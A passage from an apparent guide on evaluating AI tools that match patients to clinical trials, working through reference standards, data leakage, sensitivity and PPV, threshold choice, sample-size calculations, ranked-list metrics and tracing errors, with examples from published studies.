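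At the threshold fixed in advance, TRIAGE had a sensitivity of 78.3%, a specificity of 98.5%, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 92.6% and a negative predictive value of 94.8%. At a lower threshold, sensitivity rose to 98.7% and PPV fell to 91.2%.

These figures can't be simple counts from the 100 reviewed pairs. The predictive values imply that about one pair in five was eligible, which would be 20 of the 100, so missing even one would lower sensitivity to 95%. Either the team weighted the sample to represent the full test set, or it had another source of answers for the remaining 720 pairs. That source would most likely be actual enrolment, which Patel and colleagues also compared with the tool's results. A hospital considering TRIAGE should ask which standard was used to calculate each figure.

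On single criteria, the tool and the coordinators agreed 93.1% of the time. A second review settled ten of 25 initial disagreements in the tool's favour, and agreement rose to 94.2%. These counts don't fit together well, because 93.1% agreement leaves about 122 disagreements rather than 25, and a rise to 94.2% means about 19 changed decisions rather than ten. Perhaps the 25 were disagreements about whole patient-trial pairs, each involving several criteria.

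The ten reversals are good evidence that one coordinator's review is a weak standard. But reviewing only the disagreements can't lower the tool's score. Each reversal turns an error into a success, while cases in which the tool and the coordinator made the same mistake are not reviewed and still count as successes.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Out of 1,000 decisions, a tool and a coordinator agree on 930. Experts review the other 70 and side with the tool on 28, or 40%. Suppose that both were also wrong on 2% of the decisions they agreed on:

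| | Decisions | Tool correct if experts review only disagreements | Tool correct if experts review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and coordinator agreed | 930 | 930 | 911 |
| Tool and coordinator disagreed | 70 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 1,000 | 958 (95.8%) | 939 (93.9%) |

The experts could check a random sample of 100 agreements instead of all 930, mixed in with the disagreements so that they don't know which is which. If they found two errors, the team would estimate about 19 among all 930 and subtract them. Until a team has done this, it should treat the figure from before the second review as the main result and the later figure as a supplement.

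People tend to quote the higher figure. Healthcare Innovation's *Advocate Health Partners With Startup Lind on Clinical Trial Matching* reports agreement of more than 94%, as does Patel in VJOncology's *Validation of an AI-enabled clinical trial matching solution in cancer patients* (2026). Patel adds that the tool performs about as well as human review, but agreement with a coordinator can't establish that, because it counts the coordinator as correct by definition. He says his cancer centre is developing the tool with a start-up, so this validation was not independent. The hospital group has since begun a prospective trial.

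### Answers that come from the tool's own rules

TrialTriage agreed with its answer key on all 90 test cases, but the tool and the cases were based on the same seven criteria. Kern built the rule engine from these criteria, then prompted three LLMs to write cases and answers from them. If a patient's bilirubin had to be 1.2 or lower, the case usually gave a number above or below 1.2, or omitted the result. The test could show whether the software applied Kern's rules as he intended, but not whether the rules match what an oncologist would decide or whether the software can find a bilirubin result in a 300-page record.

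Using three LLMs instead of one varied the wording but didn't make the answers independent. Kern acknowledges this and fairly describes the result as internal consistency, but a reader who sees only "100%" will miss that. A quick check for this problem is to ask who could have proved the tool wrong. In this test, someone who disagreed with the seven rules had no way to do so.

LLM-written answers carry a similar risk even when the patients come from another source. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* describes a test on 552 pairs, with answers from a panel of five GPT-5 judges. The tools under test ran on older models from the same company, so the tools and the judges may make the same mistakes on the same sentences.

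A clinician checked 32 of the panel's answers. Agreement was 96.9% if ambiguous answers counted as agreement and 81.3% if they counted as half, so 21 answers were clearly right, one was clearly wrong, and ten were ambiguous. The sample was not representative of all 552 pairs, but ten in 32 is a lot. Researchers who don't report the number of ambiguous answers can choose almost any agreement figure between 66% and 97%.

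### Public test sets

Ready-made answers exist, and teams use them heavily. Of the 31 studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, 16 relied only on synthetic patient data.

| Test set | Patients | Size | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| n2c2 2018 | 288 people with diabetes, with two to five records each | One trial with 13 criteria | Met, not met |
| SIGIR 2016 | 58 case summaries | 3,835 judged pairs | Irrelevant, potential, eligible |
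| TREC 2021 | 75 invented patients | 35,832 judged pairs | Not relevant, excluded, eligible |
| TREC 2022 | 50 invented patients | 35,394 judged pairs | Not relevant, excluded, eligible |
| NIH-TrialBench 2026 | 126 invented patients | 1,373 trials, 990 reviewed pairs | Recommended, eligible but not recommended, ineligible |

The n2c2 set comes closest to real prescreening, although it covers a single trial and has no label for missing evidence. Two medical experts supplied the answers, and *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.54 between them. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* lists a best F1 score of 0.91 on this set. Because the experts' agreement was this low, a difference of a point or two between leading tools may be due more to how the experts labeled the set than to how well the tools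 perform.

SIGIR and TREC come from research on search engines, and their answers suit that purpose better than judging eligibility. The assessors judged only some of the possible patient-trial pairs. *SatIR* points out that sensitivity on the SIGIR set therefore covers only those pairs, so a tool gets no credit for finding a suitable trial that no one judged. The SIGIR answers also measure whether a trial is relevant to a patient rather than whether the patient is eligible, so *Accountable AI* replaced them with the GPT-5 panel's answers.

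Most of the TREC pairs are easy to classify. In the 2021 set, assessors marked 24,243 pairs, or 68%, as not relevant, and a tool can reject many of these because the trial is for another disease. *TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026) removed the irrelevant pairs and asked models only to separate eligible patients from excluded ones. The best model was right 81.8% of the time in the 2022 set, where answering "eligible" every time would score 56.5%. Anyone reading a TREC score should check whether it includes the irrelevant pairs.

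Some TREC answers are also wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues found 136 pairs across the two years that assessors had marked eligible even though the patient's age or sex was outside the trial's stated limits. *Accountable AI* analyses 59 disagreements between its tool and the TREC answers on 363 pairs, and attributes about a quarter of them, or about 15 pairs, to faulty labels or to the difference between relevance and eligibility. Even a perfect tool might therefore score only 96%. Because the estimate comes only from disagreements, it misses any pairs that the tool and TREC both got wrong.

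For NIH-TrialBench, 24 investigators from 11 NIH institutes each wrote short descriptions of patients who would suit a particular trial. Fang and colleagues, who created the set, report that TrialGPT 2.0 placed that trial in its top ten for 70% of patients, averaged across institutes. The original TrialGPT did so for 54%, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Thinking for 43%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 21%. The comparison with the two chatbots is uneven because they had to search the NIH website, while TrialGPT 2.0 received a fixed list of trials.

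Clinicians also reviewed up to ten of TrialGPT 2.0's top recommendations per patient, and for 95% of patients they would have recommended at least one. This figure doesn't measure sensitivity, as Fang and colleagues note, because nobody looked for good trials further down the list. Anyone who reuses the labels will have the same problem, because if a new tool finds different but equally good trials, there will be no labels to score them against.

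Cases written by clinicians are better than cases written by an LLM, but these investigators started from the trial. A description written to fit a protocol will probably mention the facts needed to check eligibility, and these descriptions average 116 words. Doctors write real notes for other reasons, and those notes often omit such facts or contradict each other. *Accountable AI* also cites the lack of reliable demographic data as a reason for not testing whether its tool treats patient groups differently.

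Public sets of short synthetic cases also contain too many eligible patients. In the TREC 2022 pairs that Ibrahim and colleagues used, 56% were eligible, compared with 21 of 829 patients (2.5%) known to be eligible in Texas. A PPV from a public set is therefore a poor guide to how many charts a coordinator would have to read. Public sets are useful for rejecting weak tools with little effort and for comparing two versions of the same tool, but they can't replace a test on the hospital's own records.

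### Keeping the answers out of the test

Real records bring a different risk. If a patient joined a trial, her later notes will mention it, and a tool that reads them can find the answer without checking a single criterion. This is called leakage, and it makes a tool look better than it will be in use. Five rules prevent most of it:

1. **Fix a date for each pair.** It should be the day on which the tool would have run its search. PANCR-AI used the date of the tumour board meeting before treatment.
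2. **Remove everything staff entered later.** Go by the time of entry, because a doctor may write in March about a visit in January.
3. **Use the trial as it was on that date.** This means the version of the protocol then in force, and only trials that were open.
4. **Remove every mention of the trial.** Search for its name, registry number and drug code, and take out consent forms and research coordinators' notes. Even "awaiting biopsy for study" gives away that someone thought the patient suitable.
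5. **Split the pairs by patient, trial and time.** No patient or trial in the test set should appear in the development data, and the test pairs should come from a later period.

A team can test whether it has removed the answers from the patient records by replacing the trial's text with a meaningless code and having the tool predict who qualifies. Some success is expected even with clean records, because fitter patients qualify for more trials, but a high score means that the records still contain the answers.

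The fifth rule excludes a lot of data. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients and 20 trials, which makes 4,000 pairs, and the team sets aside 50 patients and five trials for testing. That leaves 150 × 15 = 2,250 pairs for development and 50 × 5 = 250 for the test. The other 1,500 combine a development patient with a test trial or a test patient with a development trial, so the team can't use them for either purpose.

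Researchers often split their data by patient only. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on TREC 2021 and tested on the new patients of TREC 2022, but 246 of the 6,975 test pairs involved a trial that was also in the development data. This overlap probably did little harm, because repeating each trial's most common answer from the development data would have been right only 61.8% of the time. In a hospital with 20 trials, splitting by patient alone would put nearly every trial in both the development and test data. Morrison and colleagues describe a more direct problem in a study where the team trained on TREC 2021 and 2022 and tested on the 2023 set, which includes data from the earlier years.

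Whether a shared trial counts as leakage depends on how the tool will be used. In the retrospective tests of TrialGPT 2.0, clinicians' feedback on other patients, sometimes for the same trials, could shape the instructions used for the patient under test. This is a fair test if the hospital plans to tune the tool for each trial and keep using it on that trial, but the results don't predict how well the tool will do on the first day of a new trial.

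Splitting the data doesn't protect a test from what an LLM learned before the hospital got it. The public test sets have been online for years, and Morrison et al. and Ibrahim et al. both warn that models may have been trained on them. A hospital's private records are much safer, provided the team doesn't use the test pairs until it has settled the prompts, the rules and the threshold. If it changes any of these after seeing the results, it needs new pairs for the next test.

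## Measuring accuracy and setting the threshold

Once the test pairs have correct answers, scoring the tool takes only arithmetic. Judging how far to trust the scores is harder, because a tool can score well by luck when the test includes few eligible patients.

### The San Antonio test

*Translating evidence into practice* gives enough detail to recalculate every figure. The San Antonio team ran its adapted TrialGPT on the progress notes of 149 patients, all under one specialist's care, to find candidates for a single trial. Two reviewers judged each patient, and the specialist, who was also the trial's principal investigator, settled disagreements. The tool scored each patient, with scores near 3 meaning a strong match, and flagged everyone who scored at least 2.

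| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Unflagged | 2 | 135 | 137 |
| Total | 11 | 138 | 149 |

The measures follow from the counts:

- Sensitivity: 9 / 11 = 81.8%
- Specificity: 135 / 138 = 97.8%
- PPV: 9 / 12 = 75.0%
- NPV: 135 / 137 = 98.5%
- Accuracy: (9 + 135) / 149 = 96.6%

A tool that flagged nobody would have been 92.6% accurate. Sensitivity depends on only 11 people, so one more miss would have lowered it to 73%, and one fewer miss would have raised it to 91%.

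A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The team used Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula when numbers are small. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of patients and *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 9 out of 11, this gives (0.993 ± 0.287) / 1.349, or 52% to 95%. The tool might miss anywhere from one in 20 eligible patients to almost half of them. The simplest formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give an upper limit of 105%. The interval for accuracy is much narrower, at 92% to 99%, because all 149 patients count towards it.

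These intervals account only for chance in which patients were sampled, not for mistakes in the reference standard or for differences between trials, which can be large. *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* (Krückel, Fasching and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4.0 on 124 tumour board cases and six invented breast cancer protocols. Specificity stayed between 83% and 96%, but sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the trial. There were only 19 matches, about three per trial, so chance probably explains part of that range.

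### Comparing the tool with a human screener

The San Antonio team also compared the tool with a person who screens patients for the trial, using the 55 patients the tool had scored between 1 and 3.

| | Tool | Human screener |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients found, of 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Ineligible patients accepted, of 44 | 3 | 1 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 82% (52% to 95%) | 36% (15% to 65%) |
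| PPV | 75% | 80% |

Letting the tool choose the patients can make such a comparison unfair. An eligible patient who scored below 1 would have been left out, so the screener would have had no chance to find her. Here, the experts had reviewed all 149 patients, and all 11 eligible ones were among the 55, so no eligible patient was left out. A hospital that copied the design without the full review couldn't be sure of that.

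Leaving out 94 patients who were all easy to reject lowered the tool's specificity from 97.8% to 93.2%, even though it made the same three false positives in both analyses.

The difference in sensitivity, 82% against 36%, is also less certain than it looks. The tool found at least five eligible patients whom the screener missed. Even if the screener found nobody whom the tool had missed, an exact test for paired results gives *p* = 0.06, just above the usual significance level of 0.05. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one trial and one screener, who tended to exclude borderline cases.

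The tool missed two eligible patients and wrongly flagged three others. Both missed patients scored about 1.7, just below the threshold. Two of the wrongly flagged patients had Lewy body disease, which the model misclassified as psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease. The third had a recent worsening of a heart condition, which the protocol excluded for safety. Lowering the threshold could recover the two missed patients, but it wouldn't stop the model from misclassifying Lewy body disease. The tool used Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, so a current model might handle patients' notes better.

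### How prevalence changes PPV

The San Antonio patients all came from one specialist's clinic, and 7.4% of them were eligible. In a search of a whole hospital the share would probably be much lower, and so would PPV, even if the tool worked just as well:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies this formula to the sensitivity of 78.3% and specificity of 98.5% that Patel and his team reported for TRIAGE. The top row is close to the mix of patients in their test.

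| Prevalence | Eligible pairs per 10,000 | Eligible pairs flagged | Ineligible pairs flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,566 | 120 | 93% |
| 5% | 500 | 392 | 143 | 73% |
| 2.5% | 250 | 196 | 146 | 57% |
| 1% | 100 | 78 | 149 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 150 | 5% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, but the number of eligible patients falls sharply. A hospital where 1% of pairs are eligible should therefore expect to open about three charts for each eligible patient it finds, compared with barely more than one at the published PPV.

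At low prevalence, small errors in the specificity estimate can also change PPV substantially. The 95% interval for specificity in San Antonio was 93.8% to 99.3%. With 1% prevalence and 82% sensitivity, PPV would be 12% at the lower limit and 54% at the upper limit.

PPV can be low in practice. *An Information Extraction Approach to Prescreen Heart Failure Patients for Clinical Trials* (2016) describes a program that flagged 113 patients, 3.7% of those searched, for a heart failure trial. A coordinator found that 21 qualified, a PPV of 19%. The team attributed most of the false positives to criteria the program did not check, such as drug allergies, or to facts missing from the records.

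High prevalence can make a weak tool look good. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* summarises a study by Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues in which a matching system produced 23,912 candidate patient-trial pairs and oncologists confirmed 17,912 of them, or 75%. The system's F1 score was 0.82. If "confirmed" means that the patient was eligible, simply accepting every candidate pair would have scored higher:

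F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity) = 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75 = 0.86

The PPV formula also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix of patients changes. The fall in specificity in San Antonio shows that they may not. If a database query will first remove patients without the right diagnosis, the hospital should test the tool on the patients who remain.

### Choosing the threshold

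A lower threshold finds more eligible patients but gives staff more charts to read. The San Antonio counts show the cost:

| Score | Charts | Eligible patients | Charts per eligible patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 12 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 1 to just under 2 | 43 | 2 | 21.5 |
| Below 1 | 94 | 0 | – |

If the hospital lowered the threshold from 2 to 1, it would find two more eligible patients but have to read 43 more charts. That is 21.5 charts per additional patient, or about seven hours at 20 minutes per chart. If the hospital had decided beforehand to read up to 30 charts for one more eligible patient, it should choose the lower threshold. The average at the lower threshold is only five charts per patient (55 charts for 11 patients), which greatly understates the reading needed to find the last two.

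TRIAGE's reported trade-off looks more favourable. Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.13 raised sensitivity from 78.3% to 98.7%, while specificity fell only from 98.5% to 97.6%.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient-trial pairs, 1% of them eligible. Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.13 would flag about 20 more eligible patients and 89 more ineligible ones. Most hospitals would accept reviewing between five and six extra charts for each additional eligible patient.

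But the result at 0.40 is more reliable than the one at 0.13. Patel's team fixed the 0.40 threshold in advance, so the test could have shown that it worked badly. They reported 0.13 as the threshold that maximised sensitivity, so they must have chosen it after seeing how the test patients scored, and it partly fits chance features of that sample. Similarly, a threshold of 1.7 in San Antonio would probably have caught both missed patients because they happened to score about 1.7, but the next two might score 1.4 and be missed.

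Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect for the PHQ-9, a depression screening questionnaire, in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They combined data on 44,503 people and drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes. In each sample they picked the cut-off that looked best, then compared its accuracy in that sample with the accuracy of the best cut-off in the full data. Average sensitivity was 6.4 percentage points too high in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points too high in samples of 1,000.

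About 10% of the people had depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten cases, close to the 11 eligible patients in San Antonio. The size of the error may differ for matching tools, but the cause is the same. Levis and colleagues also cite a similar study of another depression questionnaire, in which the cut-off that appeared best ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100.

A hospital has to settle the threshold before testing the tool. If it has too few eligible patients to set some aside for choosing one, it should keep the vendor's threshold and treat results at any other threshold as provisional. A vendor that quotes sensitivity at an "optimal" threshold should be able to say which patients it used to find it.

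### How many patients a test needs

Many validation studies are too small to give reliable answers, warns Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, who advises against rules of thumb and in favour of a calculation for each model and setting. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give the formula for sensitivity:

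*N* = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × prevalence)

SE is the standard error, which for a 95% interval equals the wanted width divided by 3.92. Whittle and colleagues suggest a width of 0.1 or less, such as 75% to 85%. If the team expects a sensitivity of 80%, the calculation is:

1. SE = 0.1 / 3.92 = 0.0255
2. Eligible patients needed = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0255² = 246
3. Total patients needed = 246 / prevalence.

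| Prevalence | Total for an interval 10 points wide (246 eligible) | Total for an interval 20 points wide (62 eligible) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,230 | 308 |
| 7.4%, as in San Antonio | 3,323 | 831 |
| 2.5%, as in Texas | 9,835 | 2,459 |

Few hospitals could spare the staff time for the chart review in the bottom row of the table. If two reviewers each read all 2,459 charts at 20 minutes per chart, they would need about 1,640 hours in total. A random sample of 300 patients would be quicker to review, but at the Texas rate it would include only seven or eight eligible patients.

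Reviewers can save time by checking every flagged patient but only a random sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose a tool searches 1,000 patients and flags 100, 40 of them eligible, but misses ten eligible patients among the other 900. If reviewers read a random 90 of the 900 charts, each chart represents ten patients. On average they would find one missed patient and correctly estimate sensitivity at 40 / (40 + 10) = 80%. But they could easily find none or two, which would change the estimate to 100% or 67%. The interval around the estimate must include this sampling uncertainty, and it will be far too narrow if it is calculated as if reviewers had read every chart.

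Combining several trials is another way to collect enough eligible patients. The result is an average across trials and may hide a trial for which the tool finds none of the eligible patients, so the team should also report the counts for each trial. It should not treat ten patient-trial pairs from one patient as ten independent tests, because one misread note can make all ten wrong.

PPV takes less work to measure than sensitivity because reviewers need to read only flagged charts. If the team expects a PPV of 75%, they need to review 289 flagged charts to get a confidence interval 10 points wide. Vendors often have a much more precise estimate of PPV than of sensitivity, so a buyer should ask for the confidence intervals for both.

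### From single criteria to whole patients

Developers sometimes report the share of individual criteria that a tool labels correctly, because each patient provides many criteria and the sample soon becomes large. But small error rates add up across a trial's criteria, as they did for TrialGPT. If a tool labels 93% of criteria correctly and its errors are independent, its chance of labeling all the criteria correctly in a trial with 20 of them is 0.93²⁰, or 23%.

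The effect of the errors depends on whether the patient is eligible. If the tool rejects anyone who seems to fail at least one criterion, an eligible patient gets through only if it labels all 20 criteria correctly, so sensitivity is 23%. A patient who fails exactly one criterion is rejected if the tool marks any criterion as failed, even the wrong one. The tool wrongly accepts her only if it misses the real failure and labels the other 19 criteria correctly, which has a probability of 0.07 × 0.93¹⁹, or 1.8%. Specificity for such patients is therefore 98%.

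*Improving Patient Pre-screening for Clinical Trials* (2023) reports the same pattern, in a milder form, for an early LLM system. The system accepted 32 of the 65 trials for which patients were eligible, a sensitivity of about 50%, and its specificity was 84%. The main cause of the low sensitivity was 220 criteria on which the system wrongly ruled a patient out. In 85% of these cases, it had first wrongly decided that the patient's information was sufficient to check the criterion.

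Real tools usually find more eligible patients than the independent-error calculation predicts. TRIAGE agreed with coordinators on 93.1% of criteria, and there were about 18 criteria per patient-trial pair. If its errors were independent and any single error made it miss an eligible patient, its sensitivity would have been about 28%, but it was 78%. A tool can make some errors and still find a patient if it combines the labels into a score, or if most of its mistakes are "unknown" labels that don't reject anyone.

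Errors also tend to cluster in difficult records. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility* describes a test of a commercial system for a trial in a rare heart disease. The system answered 77 questions about each of 100 patients and got 7,409 of the 7,700 answers (96.2%) right. It got every answer right for only 12 patients, but that is more than the roughly five expected if errors were independent.

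The 96% "patient-level accuracy" in the same article is the average share of questions that the system answered correctly for each patient, not the share of patients it classified correctly. The investigators' review is better evidence of how well it classified patients. They accepted 43 of the system's 46 matches and disagreed with two of the 200 rejections they checked, an NPV of 99%. But if 1% of all 1,446 rejections were wrong, that would be about 14 people, so the system may have missed roughly one eligible patient for every three it found.

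A validation report should therefore give the results for whole patients first. Results for single criteria are useful for finding out what went wrong.

### Scoring a ranked list

Evaluators commonly use four measures to score the ranked lists that patient-centred tools return. Suppose five trials would suit Anna, and the tool's top ten includes three of them, in positions 1, 4 and 9.

| Measure | Question | Anna's list |
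|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at ten | Is there at least one suitable trial in the top ten? | Yes, which counts as 1 |
| Precision at ten | What share of the top ten is suitable? | 3 / 10 = 30% |
| Recall at ten | What share of all suitable trials is in the top ten? | 3 / 5 = 60% |
| nDCG at ten | How close is the order to the best possible one? | 0.59 |

The last measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), gives more credit to suitable trials near the top. A suitable trial in position *i* earns 1 / log₂(*i* + 1) points:

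- Anna's list: 1 + 0.43 + 0.30 = 1.73
- Best possible list, with all five trials in positions 1 to 5: 2.95
- nDCG: 1.73 / 2.95 = 0.59

If the same three trials were ranked 1 to 3, nDCG would rise to 0.72 and the other measures would stay the same. Evaluators can also give more points to a trial that a doctor would recommend than to one for which the patient is only eligible.

Hit rate suits a doctor who needs one good option, and Fang and colleagues made it their main measure for TrialGPT 2.0. Clinicians would recommend the first trial on the list in 88% of 188 cases drawn from four organisations' records, and at least one of the top ten in 91%. The task was fairly easy, because 144 of the cases came from a cancer centre where the tool chose among only 17 trials. Most lists were also well short of the ten-trial limit. Clinicians reviewed 440 suggestions in total, or about 2.3 per case.

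The tool had a harder search in NIH-TrialBench, which has 1,373 possible trials, and clinicians would recommend its first suggestion for only 63% of patients. Its top ten suggestions had a hit rate of 95% and a recall of 70%. The recall is lower because a list can contain a good trial and still omit the one that the case's author had in mind.

A vendor could truthfully report very different precision figures for the same tool, depending on whether a suitable trial means one the patient is eligible for or one clinicians would recommend. At a tumour board in Chicago, clinicians considered patients eligible for 327 of one tool's 339 suggestions (96%), but recommended only 45 (13%).

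Measuring recall requires someone to look for suitable trials that the tool left out. Fang and colleagues could do this thoroughly for one group of 100 patients because clinicians judged all nine available trials for each patient. The tool gave the highest rating to 103 (87%) of the 118 patient-trial pairs that the clinicians rated highest. Its ratings matched the clinicians' on 89% of all 900 pairs, but rating every trial a poor fit would have matched on 80%.

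Recall is also useful for trial-centred searches, where it is the share of all eligible patients whose charts staff will have time to read. In San Antonio, the 12 highest-scoring charts included nine of the 11 eligible patients, and the top 55 included all 11.

### When the tool leaves cases undecided

Some tools decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a person. This is sensible, but it makes accuracy figures harder to compare, because passing more of the difficult cases to a person can raise a tool's score.

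MSK-MATCH is an LLM system at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*, tested it on 731 patients and six trials. The system decided 61.9% of cases and passed the other 38.1% to human reviewers. The final decisions had an accuracy of 98.6%, sensitivity of 98.4% and specificity of 98.7%.

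Those three figures describe the system and the reviewers together, but they also put an upper limit on the system's own error rate. Errors made up 1.4% of all cases. If the system had made all of them, its error rate on the 61.9% of cases it decided would have been 1.4 / 61.9, or 2.3%. It was therefore right on at least 97.7% of those cases, which is a strong result. It might do worse on the other 38.1%, which were presumably harder.

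Rosenthal and colleagues also report that the system's explanations cut the time to review an undecided case from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. For 100 cases, people would spend about 27 minutes instead of 33 hours. A hospital that adopts such a system without paying for human review shouldn't expect 98.4% sensitivity.

Undecided cases are likely to include many of the eligible patients. A tool can reject someone on a single fact, but it needs evidence on every criterion to be sure that someone qualifies. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients are eligible:

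| | Patients | Eligible | Eligible patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the tool | 700 | 20 | 19 |
| Left undecided, then read by a coordinator | 300 | 30 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 46 |

The tool's sensitivity is 95% on the cases it decides. The whole process finds 46 of the 50 eligible patients, or 92%. If the coordinator never gets to the undecided charts, the process finds 19, or 38%. A report should give all three figures, along with the share of cases that the tool decided.

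A tool's failure to evaluate a suitable trial should also count as a miss when sensitivity is calculated. *Improving Patient Pre-screening for Clinical Trials* based its sensitivity on 146 of the 182 trials its search returned. Processing errors stopped the system from evaluating the other 36, so the figure leaves out any suitable trials among them.

Results for tools with several labels need similar care. Kern counted "ambiguous" as correct whenever it matched the answer key for TrialTriage, so agreement on all 90 cases doesn't mean the tool gave a definite answer for all 90. In the Cleveland Clinic test, only four of the 46 matches met every criterion with no data missing. The others had one or two criteria that were borderline or lacked information. Investigators called 43 of the 46 appropriate but considered only 30 patients ready to recruit. Counting just those 30 would reduce PPV from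 93% to 65%.

### What the pooled results cover

A buyer may want to compare one tool's results with those of the field. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, reviewed 121 studies and pooled the results separately for four tasks:

| Task | What counts as a correct answer | Pooled sensitivity (95% interval) | Pooled PPV |
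|---|---|---|---|
| Screening patients | The right verdict on a patient | 91% (84% to 95%) | Not pooled; 22% to 100% |
| Identifying groups of possible candidates | The right patients in the group | 70% (52% to 84%) | 69% |
| Identifying eligibility criteria | The right facts picked out of text | 80% (76% to 84%) | 84% |
| Classifying eligibility criteria | The right category for a criterion | 92% (84% to 96%) | 91% |

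Only the first two rows concern finding patients. The 92% sensitivity in the last row, which a vendor might cite, measures how well software sorts sentences. Yin and colleagues did not pool the results of the 16 studies of patient-trial matching, which reported accuracy between 75% and 98%.

For screening, the pooled sensitivity was 91%, the pooled specificity 74% and the pooled accuracy 95%. These figures don't describe any one typical tool, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and must lie between them. This mismatch can happen because different studies reported different measures, and 83% of the papers left out at least one of the five main ones.

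The studies' results also varied much more than chance would explain. *I*², which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences between studies, was above 90% for every task and measure. Yin and colleagues found signs that small studies with poor results may have gone unpublished, which would make the averages too high. Their search excluded preprints and ended in June 2024, before most of today's LLM tools came out.

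San Antonio's sensitivity of 82% is below the pooled average for screening, but its interval of 52% to 95% includes both pooled figures, 91% and 70%, so the tool could be better or worse than average. The pooled figures are more useful for planning. By the sample-size formula, a hospital would need 126 eligible patients for an interval 10 points wide if sensitivity is 91%, and 323 if it is 70%. Planning for 323 is safer.

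## Tracing errors in reading criteria and notes

Sensitivity and PPV show how many matches a tool gets wrong, but not why. Two tools that each miss 10 of 50 eligible patients may need different repairs. One may have parsed a single line of the protocol incorrectly, while the other may never have received the right notes.

### Finding the first step that failed

For each wrong match, a reviewer follows the tool's work in order and stops at the first step with a wrong result. The tool therefore has to save the trial text it used, its list of criteria, the passages it retrieved and its label for each criterion. Each step could fail for Anna:

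| Step | What the reviewer checks | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trial information | Were the protocol and recruitment status current? | The tool recommends a trial that closed last month |
| Criterion parsing | Does each criterion still mean what the protocol means? | "24 to 60 months of hormone-blocking drugs" becomes "at least 24 months" |
| Retrieval | Did the model receive the relevant passage? | The model never sees the pathology report |
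| Reading | Is the label right, given that passage? | The tool takes "suspected clot, scan clear" to mean a clot |
| Combination | Do the labels lead to the right verdict? | All labels are right, but the tool rejects Anna because one is "unknown" |

The reviewer then corrects that step by hand and reruns the later ones. If the verdict is still wrong, a later step has failed too. Tracing some correct matches in the same way is also useful, because two mistakes can cancel out.

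Outdated trial information is the easiest cause to rule out. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* points out that the published version of TrialGPT did not filter trials by recruitment status. The system in that paper requests only trials that the registry lists as recruiting. Registry entries can also be out of date, so a tool should store the date it downloaded each trial.

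Strict rules for combining criteria let small labelling errors add up. In *Cohort Discovery*, Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025) describe a model that uses such a rule for six stroke trials. Its F1 score was 0.91 on single criteria but 0.81 on whole trials.

The team then counts the errors by step and by type of criterion, such as dates or laboratory values. It should also count distinct causes. One misparsed criterion affects every patient the tool compares with that trial, so 20 wrong matches may need only one repair.

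*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* traces all 59 disagreements between VERDICT, a tool that translates criteria into formal logic, and the TREC 2021 answer key. In 31 cases, the record lacked a fact and the tool treated the gap differently from the answer key. Another 14 arose because the answer key measured relevance rather than strict eligibility. The tool misparsed criteria in ten cases, three involved criteria that no chart could settle, and one came from a trial listing that lacked its inclusion criteria. An agreed rule for missing facts would have helped more than a better parser. The mix would probably differ in a hospital, since TREC's invented records are short and leave little for retrieval to miss.

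An LLM could trace errors faster than a person, but its totals can be misleading. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human reviewers on timing errors in events that software had extracted from 52 mental health notes. The judge counted 602 errors and the reviewers counted 608. But the reviewers found 175 cases where the software had given a medication or personal detail too specific a time, and the judge missed 169 of them. A team that uses an LLM judge should compare the individual errors it finds with those a person finds.

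### Common misreadings

The examples below are invented. A washout is a period off an earlier drug before the trial treatment starts. A line of therapy is one treatment plan, often with several drugs, that continues until the cancer grows or the doctor changes the plan.

| Type | Criterion | Record | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Excludes earlier stroke | "No evidence of stroke" | Finds the word "stroke" and rejects the patient |
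| "Or" inside an exclusion | Excludes diabetes with kidney or eye disease | Eye disease, no diabetes | Excludes anyone with eye disease |
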